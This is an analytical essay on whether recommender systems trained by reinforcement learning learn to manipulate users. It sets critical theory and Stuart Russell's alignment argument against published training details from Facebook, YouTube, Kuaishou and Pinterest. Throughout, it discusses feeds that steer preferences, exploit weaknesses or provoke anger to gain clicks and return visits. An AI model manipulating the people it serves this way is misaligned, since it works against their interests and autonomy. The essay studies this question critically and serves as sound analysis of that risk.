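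Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is the best-known version of the charge that companies modify behavior for profit. Zuboff argues that companies collect data to predict what people will do, and that competition pushes them to steer people, because behavior is easiest to predict when companies influence it. In *Beyond possessive agency*, Mbioh (2025) summarizes the method in Zuboff's account as the kind of conditioning that the psychologist B. F. Skinner practiced on animals. Skinner's pigeons pressed a lever incessantly when it released food only some of the time. A feed that is only sometimes interesting is supposed to keep people scrolling in the same way.

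In Zuboff's argument, the company has a reason to change users, which the view of recommenders as mere predictors leaves out. But training could give the model the same incentive only if it rewarded the model for what people did after the model had acted on them. Supervised learning from old logs does not do this.

Mbioh, a legal scholar, groups Zuboff with theorists of echo chambers and with British and EU law, and says they all treat platforms as tools or mirrors that stand apart from their users. This is an odd description of Zuboff's view, because by Mbioh's own summary her platforms exploit people, which a mirror doesn't do. His better point is that these accounts take users' desires as given. In the slot-machine account users already crave unpredictable rewards, and in the echo-chamber account they already hold the beliefs that the feed confirms. Mason's hunter also takes the animal's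 tastes as he finds them. None of these accounts leaves much room for a system that changes what its users want. Seaver comes closer to describing such a system when he quotes the business writer Nir Eyal, whose book *Hooked* tells companies to create habits in their users, and when he compares recommenders to herding.

### Can a trap learn?

The charge of passivity therefore mostly fails. Seaver's trap has a purpose, is designed around what its prey will do and works over time. His fieldwork ended about two years before companies took up reinforcement learning, so he can't be faulted for missing long-horizon training. On CASTAC's *Platypod, Episode Six* in 2023, he objected to calling algorithms black boxes on the grounds that nobody could ever open one, since companies constantly change them, retrain them and adapt them to what users do.

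The trap at Willow even carries out a sequence of moves. Willow played hits in the first week and personalized later, giving up some variety early on so that listeners would stay long enough to enjoy it later. This is a long-horizon plan, but Mike's team thought of it. In Mason's terms, Mike was the hunter whose thought was "locked up in" the trap's parts.

Learning also happened at the level of the company. Mike boasted that Willow had measured every change to the service for its effect on listening and retention. If a company keeps the changes that bring people back and drops the others, over the years its software will come to do whatever brings people back, even where nobody there understands why it works. AI researchers call this kind of process an outer loop. Seaver described one in detail without using the term, and he saw that it directed the whole arrangement toward keeping users.

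His account has more trouble with a policy that learns its own strategy. Two music services might both want listeners to return. One might follow Mike's rule about hits, while the other trains a policy on several days of each listener's behavior. That policy might learn to play slow, sad songs late in the evening because people who heard them tended to come back sooner. Nobody at the second company would have had that idea, and perhaps nobody would have noticed it. The model of the prey would have come from training, so a researcher could not find it by interviewing every developer. Seaver's method explains why both companies want listeners to return, but it can't show how their feeds will differ.

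Seaver could answer that people at the second company chose the reward, the data and the number of days, and that they can shut the policy down. That is true, and it matters for deciding who is responsible, but it does not help anyone predict what the policy will play. To predict that, an observer needs to know what the training rewards and how far ahead it counts, which are facts about the software that the critics seldom asked for. With those two facts added, the trap describes a learned policy well enough, though this trap resets itself after every catch and its builder may not know why it works.

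Some critical work now discusses reinforcement learning by name. *Taking the Person Seriously* (Greene et al., 2023) covers the ethics of personalization based on reinforcement learning, for scholars of information systems. In *How Recommender Systems Exploit Affectability*, Romão connects Skinner's work on how consequences shape behavior to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, where exploitation means showing what already works. She treats the possible exploitation of users' biases for profit as a question of self-determination.

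Mbioh goes into the most technical detail. He describes how YouTube and TikTok test content on users and learn from the responses, and concludes that users are "training the system to trap and retain themselves". In the usual Skinner comparison, the user is the pigeon, but in reinforcement learning the software is also in the pigeon's position, because users' clicks reward it.

Two steps in Mbioh's argument are weak. First, he treats the method he describes, the multi-armed bandit, as able to plan sequences of content. Standard bandits don't plan ahead, so his claims about strategy fit long-horizon training much better. Second, he argues that with enough data the gap between what the system predicts and what users do almost vanishes, and he suggests accuracy above 90% for measures such as watch time. He bases this on the law of large numbers, but that law is about averages, and he also says,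 much as Narayanan does, that predictions about a single user are unreliable.

He proposes treating agency as something that arises between users and platforms rather than something either possesses, an idea he takes from the feminist philosopher Karen Barad. This view captures how users and platforms keep changing each other, but it makes it harder for a regulator to say which part of the system to alter.

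Philosophers who start from AI locate the purpose in the software. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* treats news recommenders, among other software, as agents with goals of their own, whose reward depends on what the user does. Such an agent benefits by steering the user toward whatever earns it the most reward, whether or not the user would want that. Seaver would look for the people who set the reward. Both descriptions can be true of one service, since a company can choose the goal and leave the software to find the means.

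## The alignment researchers' case: systems that learn to change their users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known version of the claim that software can gain by changing its users. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Engineers usually build a machine to pursue a fixed objective, and Russell fears that a capable machine will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. He thought social media feeds were already doing this.

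### The argument in *Human Compatible*

Russell makes the argument in one paragraph, which Zach Freitas-Groff (2021) quotes at length in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* Russell says companies typically design their algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the algorithm presents. He argues that the solution is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to present things they already like, because a company can then feed them items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In his account, the algorithm therefore learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

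A system could gain clicks by making a user more predictable, even if she becomes no keener on clicking. Suppose a user is in the mood for left-wing posts on half of all days and for right-wing posts on the other half. She clicks on one in five posts that suit her mood and on none that don't. A system with no information about her mood gets a click from one post in ten, whichever side it picks. If she became a committed partisan of either side, it could get a click from one in five by showing her that side's posts. Suppose that converting her takes 200 posts, and she clicks on only 5% of them. The system gets 10 fewer clicks over those posts than it otherwise would have. After that it gains an extra click for every ten posts, so it makes up the loss after another 100 posts.

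### Precursors

In *Unknowable Manipulators*, Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) treated running a social network's feed as a reinforcement learning problem. The state includes an estimate of the user's mental state, the actions are pieces of content, and the reward is the network's profit or a proxy such as time spent on the site. They described a program that had learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner, and suggested that a system rewarded only for profit might find similar weaknesses in people.

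They illustrated this with a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. He can ask customers to buy another, or put up advertisements showing people enjoying themselves. He can also hand out free snacks so salty that everyone gets thirsty, which most customers won't recognize as a sales technique. A feed could similarly show a student content chosen to exhaust her, then an advertisement for an energy drink. Or it could encourage a group of friends to talk in a way that leaves one of them out, because a lonely person is more likely to join a dating site.

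The free snacks are a clearer example of the mechanism than political extremism, because the owner loses money on them at first and profits later. An owner who judged each item only by what it earned when he handed it over would never give snacks away.

Albanie and colleagues had little evidence that any feed behaved like this, and they were writing mainly about the next generation of systems. They cited one study to show that reinforcement learning already worked well for choosing content, but that study used a contextual bandit to choose news articles, and bandits don't plan ahead. Their real-world case involved learning by people rather than by an algorithm. In 2016, companies chasing advertising revenue found by trial and error that fake political stories drew the most clicks. As a short-term safeguard, they proposed a partial firewall that would limit how much the system learns about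 users' responses, though they admitted that this could make the service harder to improve.

Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019) that companies optimize what is easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent, and that these measures are only weakly related to what users care about. This can be true even if the software never learns to change anyone. They were writing for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

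They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time every year. If better recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. They mainly argued, though, that the work would help align much more capable AI, because recommenders would let researchers test ideas on real people at scale. They guessed that solving alignment for recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the larger problem, and that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on it full time. Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

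### What the training rewards

A model trained only to predict clicks doesn't behave as Russell's paragraph describes, because supervised training doesn't reward it for making users easier to predict next month. Reinforcement learning can, but only if its horizon is longer than the time it takes to change someone. In the example of the moderate user, suppose the discount factor γ, applied at each post, is 0.99. A click 200 posts from now then counts for about 13% of a click today. Converting her loses 4.3 discounted clicks and gains only 1.3, so the learner gets more reward by leaving her alone. With γ = 0.999, converting her loses 9 and gains 82. Both settings would count as long-horizon training, but only the second rewards the behavior that worries Russell.

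Feeds can also push people toward extremes without any reward for doing so. A system that shows political posts because people click on them may make some users more political. Their new clicks go into the log, and the next version of the model learns to show them more of the same. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes this kind of feedback loop. In its account, fast emotional reactions such as anger and envy are more frequent and more consistent across users than considered judgments, so an algorithm that learns from behavior mostly learns to provoke them. Because these reactions are already predictable, the system does not have to make them so.

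Even a recommender that optimizes only for the next click can exploit a user's weaknesses. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) models a recommender that picks one video a day, always the one the user is most likely to watch. The model separates users' preferences from their irrationalities, and a recommender can gain from knowing either. When a version started with no knowledge of its 150 users, they watched fewer than 40% of its picks at first, but that share rose as it learned.

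A company's A/B tests may also favor a feed that changes users, because they form an outer loop that selects among versions of the feed. David Krueger and colleagues have studied outer loops in experiments. A company could remove the incentive in Russell's argument by shortening the training horizon, but this would not address outer loops, feedback from retraining or the exploitation of existing weaknesses.

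### Freitas-Groff's question

Freitas-Groff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change its users, but he was surprised by the claim that this was already happening. He thought it was hard to make people more predictable, so any gain from doing so would be swamped by noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already liked. In the example above, if the 200 posts converted only one user in a hundred, the system would need another 10,000 posts per user to recover its losses.

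He also distinguished changing users' preferences from giving them new information. A recommender might introduce someone to a YouTube channel because people who find that channel go on to watch many of its videos. This is a plan with a delayed payoff, but the viewer's tastes may not have changed. He posted his question on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2021 and asked for empirical evidence.

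Nobody who replied had direct evidence of a recommender that had learned to change preferences. One commenter, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation, that feeds are extreme because people click on extreme political content and the system maximizes clicks. Another, nora, answered that if preferences can be changed and the algorithm is strong enough to detect this, there will be strong pressure toward the behavior Russell described. She thought both conditions probably held. Ozzie Gooen pointed to stories of people whose politics had hardened after long exposure to cable news. Freitas-Groff replied that such changes take prolonged exposure, and that the clicks a system got from all those recommendations would far outweigh any later gain from changing the viewer.

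The most useful exchange was about how to tell the explanations apart. Sam Clarke doubted that any deployed model had goals, and thought it didn't matter as long as changing users was a good way to score well in training. reallyeli proposed asking what training would have produced if extreme content had no effect on how predictable people became, and guessed that it would have produced the same feed, because extreme content gets clicks immediately. If so, Russell's explanation is unnecessary. Freitas-Groff had suggested exposing one group of people to a recommender and comparing how predictable they were with a second group. This experiment could show that recommenders make people more predictable, but not that the system had learned to do so because it improved its score in training.

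### Facebook's notifications

A commenter named Flodorner gave the only example of a deployed system trained by reinforcement learning. Facebook had used the system to decide which notifications to send. Learning this made Flodorner more worried, though he couldn't tell whether a bandit would have done just as well.

Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Horizon*, explain why Facebook made the change. It had previously scored each notification by predicting clicks and other responses, much as a feed ranks posts. The engineers found that this missed effects that appeared long after the decision or that they couldn't trace to a particular notification. They replaced it, for certain types of notification, with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward, Q, from each available action. There were two actions, and the rule was roughly:

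send if Q(send) − Q(drop) is large enough; otherwise drop

The reward counted interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. The engineers retrained the network every day on tens of millions of examples from people receiving its notifications. In an A/B test, the network initially matched the old system and soon outperformed it. For people who manage Facebook pages, the training data covered several weeks, and the new policy raised daily, weekly and monthly activity.

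Horizon includes a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. A problem passes only if the state has some feature that the system's actions can change and that also predicts reward. When the state describes a person, the tool is in effect testing whether the system can change something about that person that increases later reward, which comes close to Russell's premise. The feature might be as trivial as the number of notifications the person has received that week, so passing the check doesn't mean that the system can change anyone's preferences.

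Facebook's results weaken the objection that delayed effects must disappear in the noise, since a company with this much data could detect and act on them. But the results don't show that the notifications changed what anyone wanted. Better timing would explain the rise in activity just as well, and a system that can only send or drop a message has far less influence over a person than one that chooses everything they watch.

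### How much attention the field paid

In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their essay conceding that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". They were responding to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind who did his PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. Shah was unsure whether there was a major problem. He also thought that work on recommenders would do little for AI alignment, because he saw alignment as concerned with systems that deliberately make plans in new situations, and he didn't think recommenders did this.

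Others treated recommenders as an alignment problem in their own right. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) collected cases in which companies had modified real systems to serve human values. *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* suggested that a well-aligned recommender could save thousands of lives by pointing donors to effective charities. Jonathan Stray works at the center Russell founded, but his 2023 paper with Thorburn and Bengani, *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, called the evidence for filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes "mixed".

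Russell stated the argument more firmly in December 2023 than he had in July. In his *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate subcommittee in July, he attributed it to "theoretical analysis and simulations", citing a simulation study he had written with Micah Carroll and others. He appealed to common sense for the link between extreme views and predictability, and complained that the companies' secrecy prevented large-scale experiments. In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), written for a Senate forum on AI in December, he dropped these qualifications and wrote that recommenders "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies", though he reported no new experiment.

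The December statement uses recommenders mainly as an early, simple example of what more intelligent systems might do with a badly chosen objective, and other alignment work uses them in the same way. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) analyzes what happens when a reward function leaves out things people care about, and mentions clickbait in its closing section on broader impact. Ashton and Franklin (2022) opened a workshop talk on preference manipulation with Russell's sentence about the user's mind. getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI*, a summary of an interview with Russell, describes the harm from recommenders as a mathematical result about incomplete objectives. Such a result can show what strong optimization would do, but not how strongly any real feed optimizes or over what period.

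Researchers who borrow the example this way have little reason to examine how particular companies train their systems. Russell based his case on click-through, where his mechanism is weakest, the same year Facebook's engineers described a deployed system that optimized for long-term value. Shah's skepticism about harm was reasonable given the evidence, but whether he was right that recommenders don't plan depended on how companies trained them.

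Someone who co-wrote the 2019 essay raised this point with Shah, arguing that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning and could carry out new sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah answered that most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before. This may well be true of Facebook's notifications, but a system that repeats what worked can still learn to change its users if it is rewarded for results over a long enough period. Similarly, a bar owner who knows nothing about thirst can end up serving salty snacks by repeating whatever he did on the nights with the highest total sales.

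## How YouTube trained a recommender by reinforcement learning

Companies seldom publish what they reward a recommender for, or over what period. But *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google trained one part of YouTube's recommender, including what the reward was and the number of hours over which Google added it up.

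The researchers wanted software that would maximize "each user's long term satisfaction with the system", though they measured satisfaction by what users did, such as clicking and watching. They trained a candidate generator, one of many that nominated videos for YouTube's home page and for the panel beside a playing video. A separate ranking model scored the nominations before anyone saw them, so the new system didn't control whether a video it nominated appeared.

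### A probability for every video

The system represents each user by a list of numbers called the state. When the user watches a video, a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, computes a new state from the old one, a list of numbers representing the video, and details such as the device and the time. Videos that the user ignored don't change the state, because the engineers assumed that people hardly notice them.

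Each video in the catalog has its own list of numbers, which the system combines with the user's list into a score, much as in matrix factorization. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(video) = e^(score of that video) / Σ e^(score of each video in the catalog)

The policy is the set of probabilities assigned to the videos. With only three videos, scoring 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. YouTube's catalog has millions of videos, too many to include in the calculation for every request, so the live system finds the highest-scoring videos and calculates probabilities only for those.

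The engineers trained the policy with REINFORCE, a standard method from a family known as policy gradients. For each video that a user clicked in the logs, training changes the network's parameters in proportion to

R × ∇ log p(video)

Here ∇ log p(video) is the direction of change that makes the video more probable for users in that state, and R is the reward that followed. The more watching that followed a video, the more its probability rises. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, other videos become less probable.

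Chen and colleagues summed R over a period of 4 to 10 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is minutes watched. One viewer clicks on a video with a lurid thumbnail, watches for six minutes and closes the app. Another, in the same state, clicks on a duller video, watches for four minutes and then spends 40 minutes on other videos. A model that predicts only the response to each video would rank the lurid one higher, but REINFORCE credits the duller one with all 44 minutes. One evening is weak evidence, since the second viewer may have had more free time, but training averages over many evenings. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says that reducing clickbait was one of the original motives for optimizing longer-term measures.

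### Learning from other systems' choices

A chess program can learn by playing its latest policy against itself millions of times. YouTube's engineers could not train their recommender this way, because measuring the reward for a recommendation requires showing it to a user. They had to train it mostly on logs of what other recommenders had shown, and a system trained on those logs without correction picks up the biases of the recommenders that produced them.

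Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ten imaginary items worth rewards of 1 to 10. An older policy had shown the worst item 18% of the time and the best one only 2%. Without correction, the new policy learned to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the older policy had shown it. It chose the best item less than 5% of the time, and the items worth 5 and 6 about 14% of the time each.

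The remedy is off-policy correction, which multiplies each logged example by an importance weight:

weight = p(video) / β(video)

where β is the probability that the older systems would have shown that video to that user. If the new policy would show a video 2% of the time and the older systems showed it 0.5% of the time, each logged showing counts four times. In the simulation, this was enough for the learner to find the best item even though the older policy had hardly ever shown it.

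YouTube had no record of β, the probability that its existing systems would show a given video. The team didn't control many of the other recommenders, and some of them always made the same choice in the same situation. The engineers therefore trained a second softmax to estimate β from the same user state. They also capped the weight at about 20 (e³) to keep a few very large weights from dominating the training. When they later raised the cap to about 148 (e⁵), watch time fell by 0.52%. They suspected that the policy had overfitted to a few videos that had earned high rewards by chance.

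Chen and colleagues made another compromise, which matters more than the cap for the question of planning. A full correction would also adjust for how often the new policy would bring users to that state, and for every later choice that contributed to R. These ratios are multiplied together, so if the new policy were twice as likely as the old systems to make each of the next 20 choices, the weight would exceed a million. Chen and colleagues dropped both adjustments and accepted a slightly biased result.

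The resulting method is close to a contextual bandit whose reward is counted over several hours. It learns which video did best as the next recommendation, given what the older systems showed afterward, and never plans a sequence of its own. It can still learn the behavior that worries alignment researchers. In the earlier two-item example, users click A half the time, and click B 30% of the time at first and 70% after that. An older system that ranks by predicted clicks will keep showing B to anyone who has seen it once. In the logs, a first showing of B therefore leads to an average of 3.1 clicks over five steps, compared with 2.5 for A. The new policy learns to show B to newcomers, and the older system keeps showing it to them. This requires that the logs include some newcomers who saw B, and that the later clicks make up for the initial loss within the reward window.

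### Filling a page

YouTube shows many videos at once, and a policy that has learned to pick the single best one may have no idea what to put second. Chen and colleagues gave up on scoring whole sets of videos, since there are far too many. They assumed instead that the software fills the page by drawing K times from the policy and removing duplicates, that the user picks at most one video, and that a video's value doesn't depend on its neighbors. A video with probability p then appears with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Training for that probability, rather than for p itself, multiplies each update by one more factor:

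K(1 − p)^(K−1)

With K = 16, a video that the policy gives a probability of 0.001 has a 1.6% chance of appearing. Its factor is 16 × 0.999¹⁵, or about 15.8, so training pushes its probability up almost sixteen times as hard as it otherwise would. A video with a probability of 0.3 already has a 99.7% chance of appearing. Its factor is 16 × 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.08, so training barely changes its probability, and the remaining probability goes to other good videos.

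In a second simulation, one of the ten items was worth 10, another 9, and the rest 1. The ordinary correction put nearly all the probability on the item worth 10, while the version for K = 2 also kept a large share on the item worth 9.

### The live tests

Chen and colleagues then tried three changes, one after another, on YouTube's users:

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
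| Training on some randomized recommendations | +0.07% | – |
| Off-policy correction | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The first test concerned exploration. Recommending videos entirely at random would have shown people unsuitable ones, so the software kept the most likely candidates and drew the rest at random from a longer list of fairly likely ones. It did this for 5% of users. One model was trained partly on their responses, and a comparison model was trained on the same amount of data collected without randomness. The first model did slightly better. An earlier trial had found that serving the randomized picks made no measurable difference to watch time, so the gain came from what the model learned from the responses.

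Off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that came from outside the most-nominated videos. People also viewed more videos, which the engineers took as a sign that they were "getting more enjoyment". That interpretation is generous, because the same watch time spread over more videos means less time on each, and people also spend less time on each video when they can't find anything they like.

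The top-K correction had the largest effect. Time per video rose by about 1%, and setting K back to 1 reduced watch time by 0.66%. YouTube had reached its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, according to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), so if the gain in watch time held across the service, it would come to 8.5 million hours daily.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls this the "cleanest public case" of a formal result from the field at work in a sophisticated production system. But he points out that Chen and colleagues didn't show that the gains came from the sequential effect, the effect of today's recommendation on what the user does later. They didn't try other discount factors, and in their simulations recommendations have no effect on the user. Rawat attributes the measured gains to changes in which videos got exposure and how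 the policy spread its probability over a page, "rather than measured dynamic preference formation".

The design of the tests supports his claim. In each test, the new model and its comparison model had the same reward function, so no test compared a model rewarded for hours of watching with one rewarded only for the next video. The 0.85% gain shows that nominating sixteen good candidates works better than nominating one. The longer-term reward may have helped too, and the engineers presumably had some reason for keeping it, but they published no evidence that it helped.

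### Putting a long-term value on a page

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, came closer to making the missing comparison. YouTube's ranker at the time scored each video by its expected immediate engagement. Ie and colleagues replaced this score with an estimate of long-term value, which is the engagement with the video plus a discounted estimate of later engagement.

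Their method, SlateQ, deals with the fact that pages are too numerous to evaluate. From 1,000 candidates one can make more than 10²³ different pages of ten. SlateQ assumes that a user picks at most one video from a page, and that what happens next depends only on the video picked. The value of a page is then a sum over its videos:

value of page = Σ (chance that the user picks the video × long-term value of the video)

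YouTube already had a model that predicted clicks, which could supply the first number in each product. The chance that a viewer picks a video depends on what else is on the page, as a small example from Ie and colleagues shows. One video has an appeal of 2 and a long-term value of 0.8, and two others each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1. Leaving without choosing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. The chance of each outcome is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all the outcomes. A page with the appealing video and one of the others is worth (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1)/4, or 0.65. A page with the two less appealing videos is worth 2/3, because the appealing video no longer draws viewers away from a better one. Sorting videos by appeal times value would miss the better page, since it puts the appealing video first at 1.6. The live test used that sort anyway, as YouTube's existing ranker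 did with its own scores.

The system learned long-term values from pairs of consecutive visits to the home page. When someone watched a video and later came back, the training target for that video was the engagement with it plus the estimated value of the next page the person got. Since that estimate included an estimate for the visit after it, value could pass backward along a chain of visits. Ie and colleagues discounted by the time between visits and capped the chain at a number of days that they did not report. This horizon is longer than the few hours that Chen and colleagues used.

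Before testing this on people, the researchers built a simulation in which users' interests change. It has 20 topics, 14 of them low quality. Watching a video on a topic shifts the user's interest in it, usually upward if the user already liked it. Each user starts with a fixed amount of time, and good videos use it up more slowly. Ie and colleagues gave the recommender direct access to users' interests to study "how our RL methods learn to influence user interests". The best long-horizon version got 5% more engagement than a myopic one and recommended better videos, though the version they later took to YouTube gained only 1.3%. Influencing users led to better recommendations here because the researchers had made good videos keep users watching longer. If bad videos had done so, the same training would have steered users toward those.

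The live experiment ran for three weeks on a small share of YouTube's traffic. The new ranker had the same network structure and inputs as the existing one but predicted long-term instead of immediate engagement. Its users had sessions with more engagement time throughout the experiment, and the difference was statistically significant. Ie and colleagues show the size of the gain only in a chart.

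This is better evidence that the horizon matters than the REINFORCE tests, though it has gaps. YouTube's ranker combines engagement with several other predictions. Swapping in a new engagement number can change how heavily engagement counts relative to the others, and a heavier weight might raise watch time by itself. The result is also weak evidence of how the ranker kept people watching. Ie and colleagues suggest that a long horizon could help by probing a user's interests, which would mean finding out what people already like. That would lengthen sessions, but so would making users keener.

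### The "addiction machine"

The public heard about REINFORCE from *The New York Times*, which published Kevin Roose's "The Making of a YouTube Radical" in June 2019. The article is about Caleb Cain, a college dropout who went to YouTube for information and ended up deep in far-right videos. Former extremists had kept mentioning YouTube to Roose, and the company's executives were "cagey" when he asked about it. His breakthrough was a video of a conference talk by a Google Brain researcher. It had fewer than a thousand views, and he needed experts to explain it, he said in an interview reported in WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019).

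Roose called the algorithm a "long-term addiction machine" and wrote that YouTube wanted to raise engagement over time by working out which recommendations would broaden people's tastes. He is right about engagement over time, but "long-term" is a stretch for a reward that stops after ten hours at most. A video that strengthened someone's habit over several weeks would be rewarded only for the extra watching it caused the same day. The ranker that scored REINFORCE's nominations was also myopic, at least until Ie and colleagues ran their experiment. The training objective did not include broadening tastes, although the policy did nominate many more videos that the older systems had neglected.

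The most quoted line from the talk was by Minmin Chen, the lead author of the REINFORCE paper: "We can really lead the users towards a different state." Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube’s algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, thought it had a "dystopic ring". The state is the list of numbers that represents a user's history, and it changes whenever someone watches something unfamiliar, so the remark is fairly tame to an engineer. But the critics had a point. Chen and colleagues wrote that the state was meant to capture users' evolving interests, so moving users to a different state could also mean changing what they want.

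YouTube's officials denied that their recommendations steered people toward extreme content. They told Roose that in internal tests, people who watched one extreme video were, on average, recommended more moderate ones, but they wouldn't share the data. Hmm Daily's *shocking youtube defense makes no sense* (2019) pointed out that this doesn't show where viewers of moderate videos are sent. Suppose the software finds that two audiences will watch each other's videos and sends traffic both ways. If one person arrives for a neo-Nazi video and a thousand arrive for a lecture by the psychologist Jordan Peterson, the software sends one person toward the lecture and a thousand toward the neo-Nazi video.

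The denial also didn't mention the training method. To find out whether REINFORCE itself steered people toward particular kinds of videos, YouTube would have had to compare users who got its nominations with users who didn't, and see what each group was watching some months later. The live tests created groups roughly like these for a few days at a time, although both groups usually got some version of REINFORCE. Chen and colleagues published how long the groups watched and how many videos they viewed, but not what the videos were about.

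## Training for return visits, and how much of the industry does it

The YouTube systems rewarded engagement over a few hours or a limited number of visits. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trained part of its feed on how soon people come back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo et al., 2023) describes the method, Reinforcement Learning for User Retention (RLUR), which Kuaishou had already launched across the app by then.

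### Shortening the gap between visits

A session starts when someone opens Kuaishou and ends when she leaves. On each request for more videos, eight models predict her response to each candidate, such as how long she will watch it and whether she will like it, forward it or comment. As at X, the software ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of these predictions and shows the top six.

Facebook's staff set their weights by hand, but at Kuaishou RLUR uses a neural network to choose new weights for every request. The network outputs eight numbers between 0 and 4, based on the user's age, gender and location, their behavior in the previous three requests, and details of the candidate videos. Learning to choose eight numbers is much easier than learning to choose among millions of videos, but the policy can only favor kinds of response that other models already predict. Rawat describes a similar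 system at a Chinese hotel chain, where a reinforcement learner picks the average discount and a conventional optimizer allocates the rooms.

The last request of each session earns a penalty equal to the time until the user next opens the app. The other requests earn nothing. Training looks for the policy that minimizes

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where each T is the gap after one session and γ is 0.95. The discount applies only between sessions, so the first request of a long session counts as much as the last. The gap that comes fourteen sessions after the next one counts about half as much. That is two weeks away for someone who opens the app once a day, and less than three days away for someone who opens it five times a day. The sum has no final term, which is what the engineers mean by an infinite horizon.

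Cai and colleagues equate shorter gaps between visits with better retention, and treat retention as a reflection of satisfaction. But the sum favors frequent checking. Someone who watches for an hour every evening is away for 23 hours at a time. If she split that hour into six evenly spaced ten-minute visits, she would be away for less than four hours at a time and the penalty would be far smaller, though she comes back every day either way.

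### A reward that arrives days late

Kuaishou may wait hours or days to learn how long a user stayed away. By then the policy has changed, and training the new policy on the old data can make it unstable. Cai and colleagues found one standard algorithm so unstable that they left it out of their live test.

RLUR deals with the delay in two ways. First, it adds faster rewards. A network estimates future watch time and interactions, plus a bonus for situations the system has rarely met, and the policy trains on this estimate together with the estimate of future gaps. RLUR therefore optimizes engagement as well as retention. Second, it gives less weight to examples in which the current policy would act very differently from the policy that produced the data.

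Gaps are also noisy, because people stay away for reasons that have nothing to do with the videos. To adjust for this, the engineers divide each gap by a predicted gap. Suppose 60% of gaps are shorter than 20 hours, and a model gives one user a 75% chance of returning within that time. The engineers multiply the remaining 25% by 20 hours to get a predicted gap of 5 hours. If she stays away for 10 hours, the penalty is 10/5, or 2. For a user with only a 20% chance of returning within 20 hours, the predicted gap is 16 hours, and the penalty for the same absence is about 0.6. The division gives the policy less credit for users who would have come back soon anyway. Kuaishou also trains separate policies for its more active and less active users, so that the habits of the most active don't dominate.

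In the live test, Kuaishou compared RLUR with the cross-entropy method, which searches for good weights by trying many sets and keeping the best. After 100 days, people in the RLUR group opened the app 0.45% more often, and the group had 0.2% more daily users, which would be 200,000 people a day on a service with 100 million daily users. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seventh-day retention 0.063% higher.

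Most of the measures rose slowly for 80 days and sharply for the next 20. Cai and colleagues attribute the rise to continued training but don't explain why it sped up. A gain that builds over months could also come from users forming a habit, which can't be separated from the effect of training in this test.

It also doesn't show how much the long horizon contributed, because the two groups' systems differed in other ways too. The engineers did compare horizons in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs. Simulated users returned after 2.00 days on average when the system counted only the next gap between visits, and after 1.96 days when it also counted later gaps, with a γ of 0.9. Adding the remedies for delay, noise and bias cut the average to 1.89 days, a larger improvement than the longer horizon gave.

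*RecoMind* (2025) reports a live test with 40 million users of a video streaming platform, comparing a ranking policy trained on the value of the whole session with one that optimized only a single step ahead. The session-trained policy increased the number of watches by 8.85%. This is many times the gains that Kuaishou reported, which may mean that the one-step policy was a weak baseline.

### Predicting return without full reinforcement learning

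Pinterest, where people save images called Pins, has aimed at retention with ordinary prediction. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, thought existing reinforcement learning methods often couldn't handle sequences that last days and include thousands of recommended items. They chose instead to focus on revisits to saved Pins, which happen sooner and tend to accompany people's return to the platform.

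Pinterest's ranker already predicted taps, saves and clicks. The team added a prediction of a new label, which marks a Pin that a user saved and then either saw again on her own profile the same day or tapped there within a week. They gave this prediction 1.27 times the weight of a save. In a two-month test in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, the new ranker raised the number of active users by 0.1% and total time spent by 0.39%. Pinterest now uses it to choose the related Pins shown under an opened one, a part of the service that accounts for about half its traffic.

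The new target also changed what people saved, although none of the ranker's weights is tied to a topic. Saves rose most for topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, whose Pins people are likely to save and revisit, and fell for topics such as finance and health.

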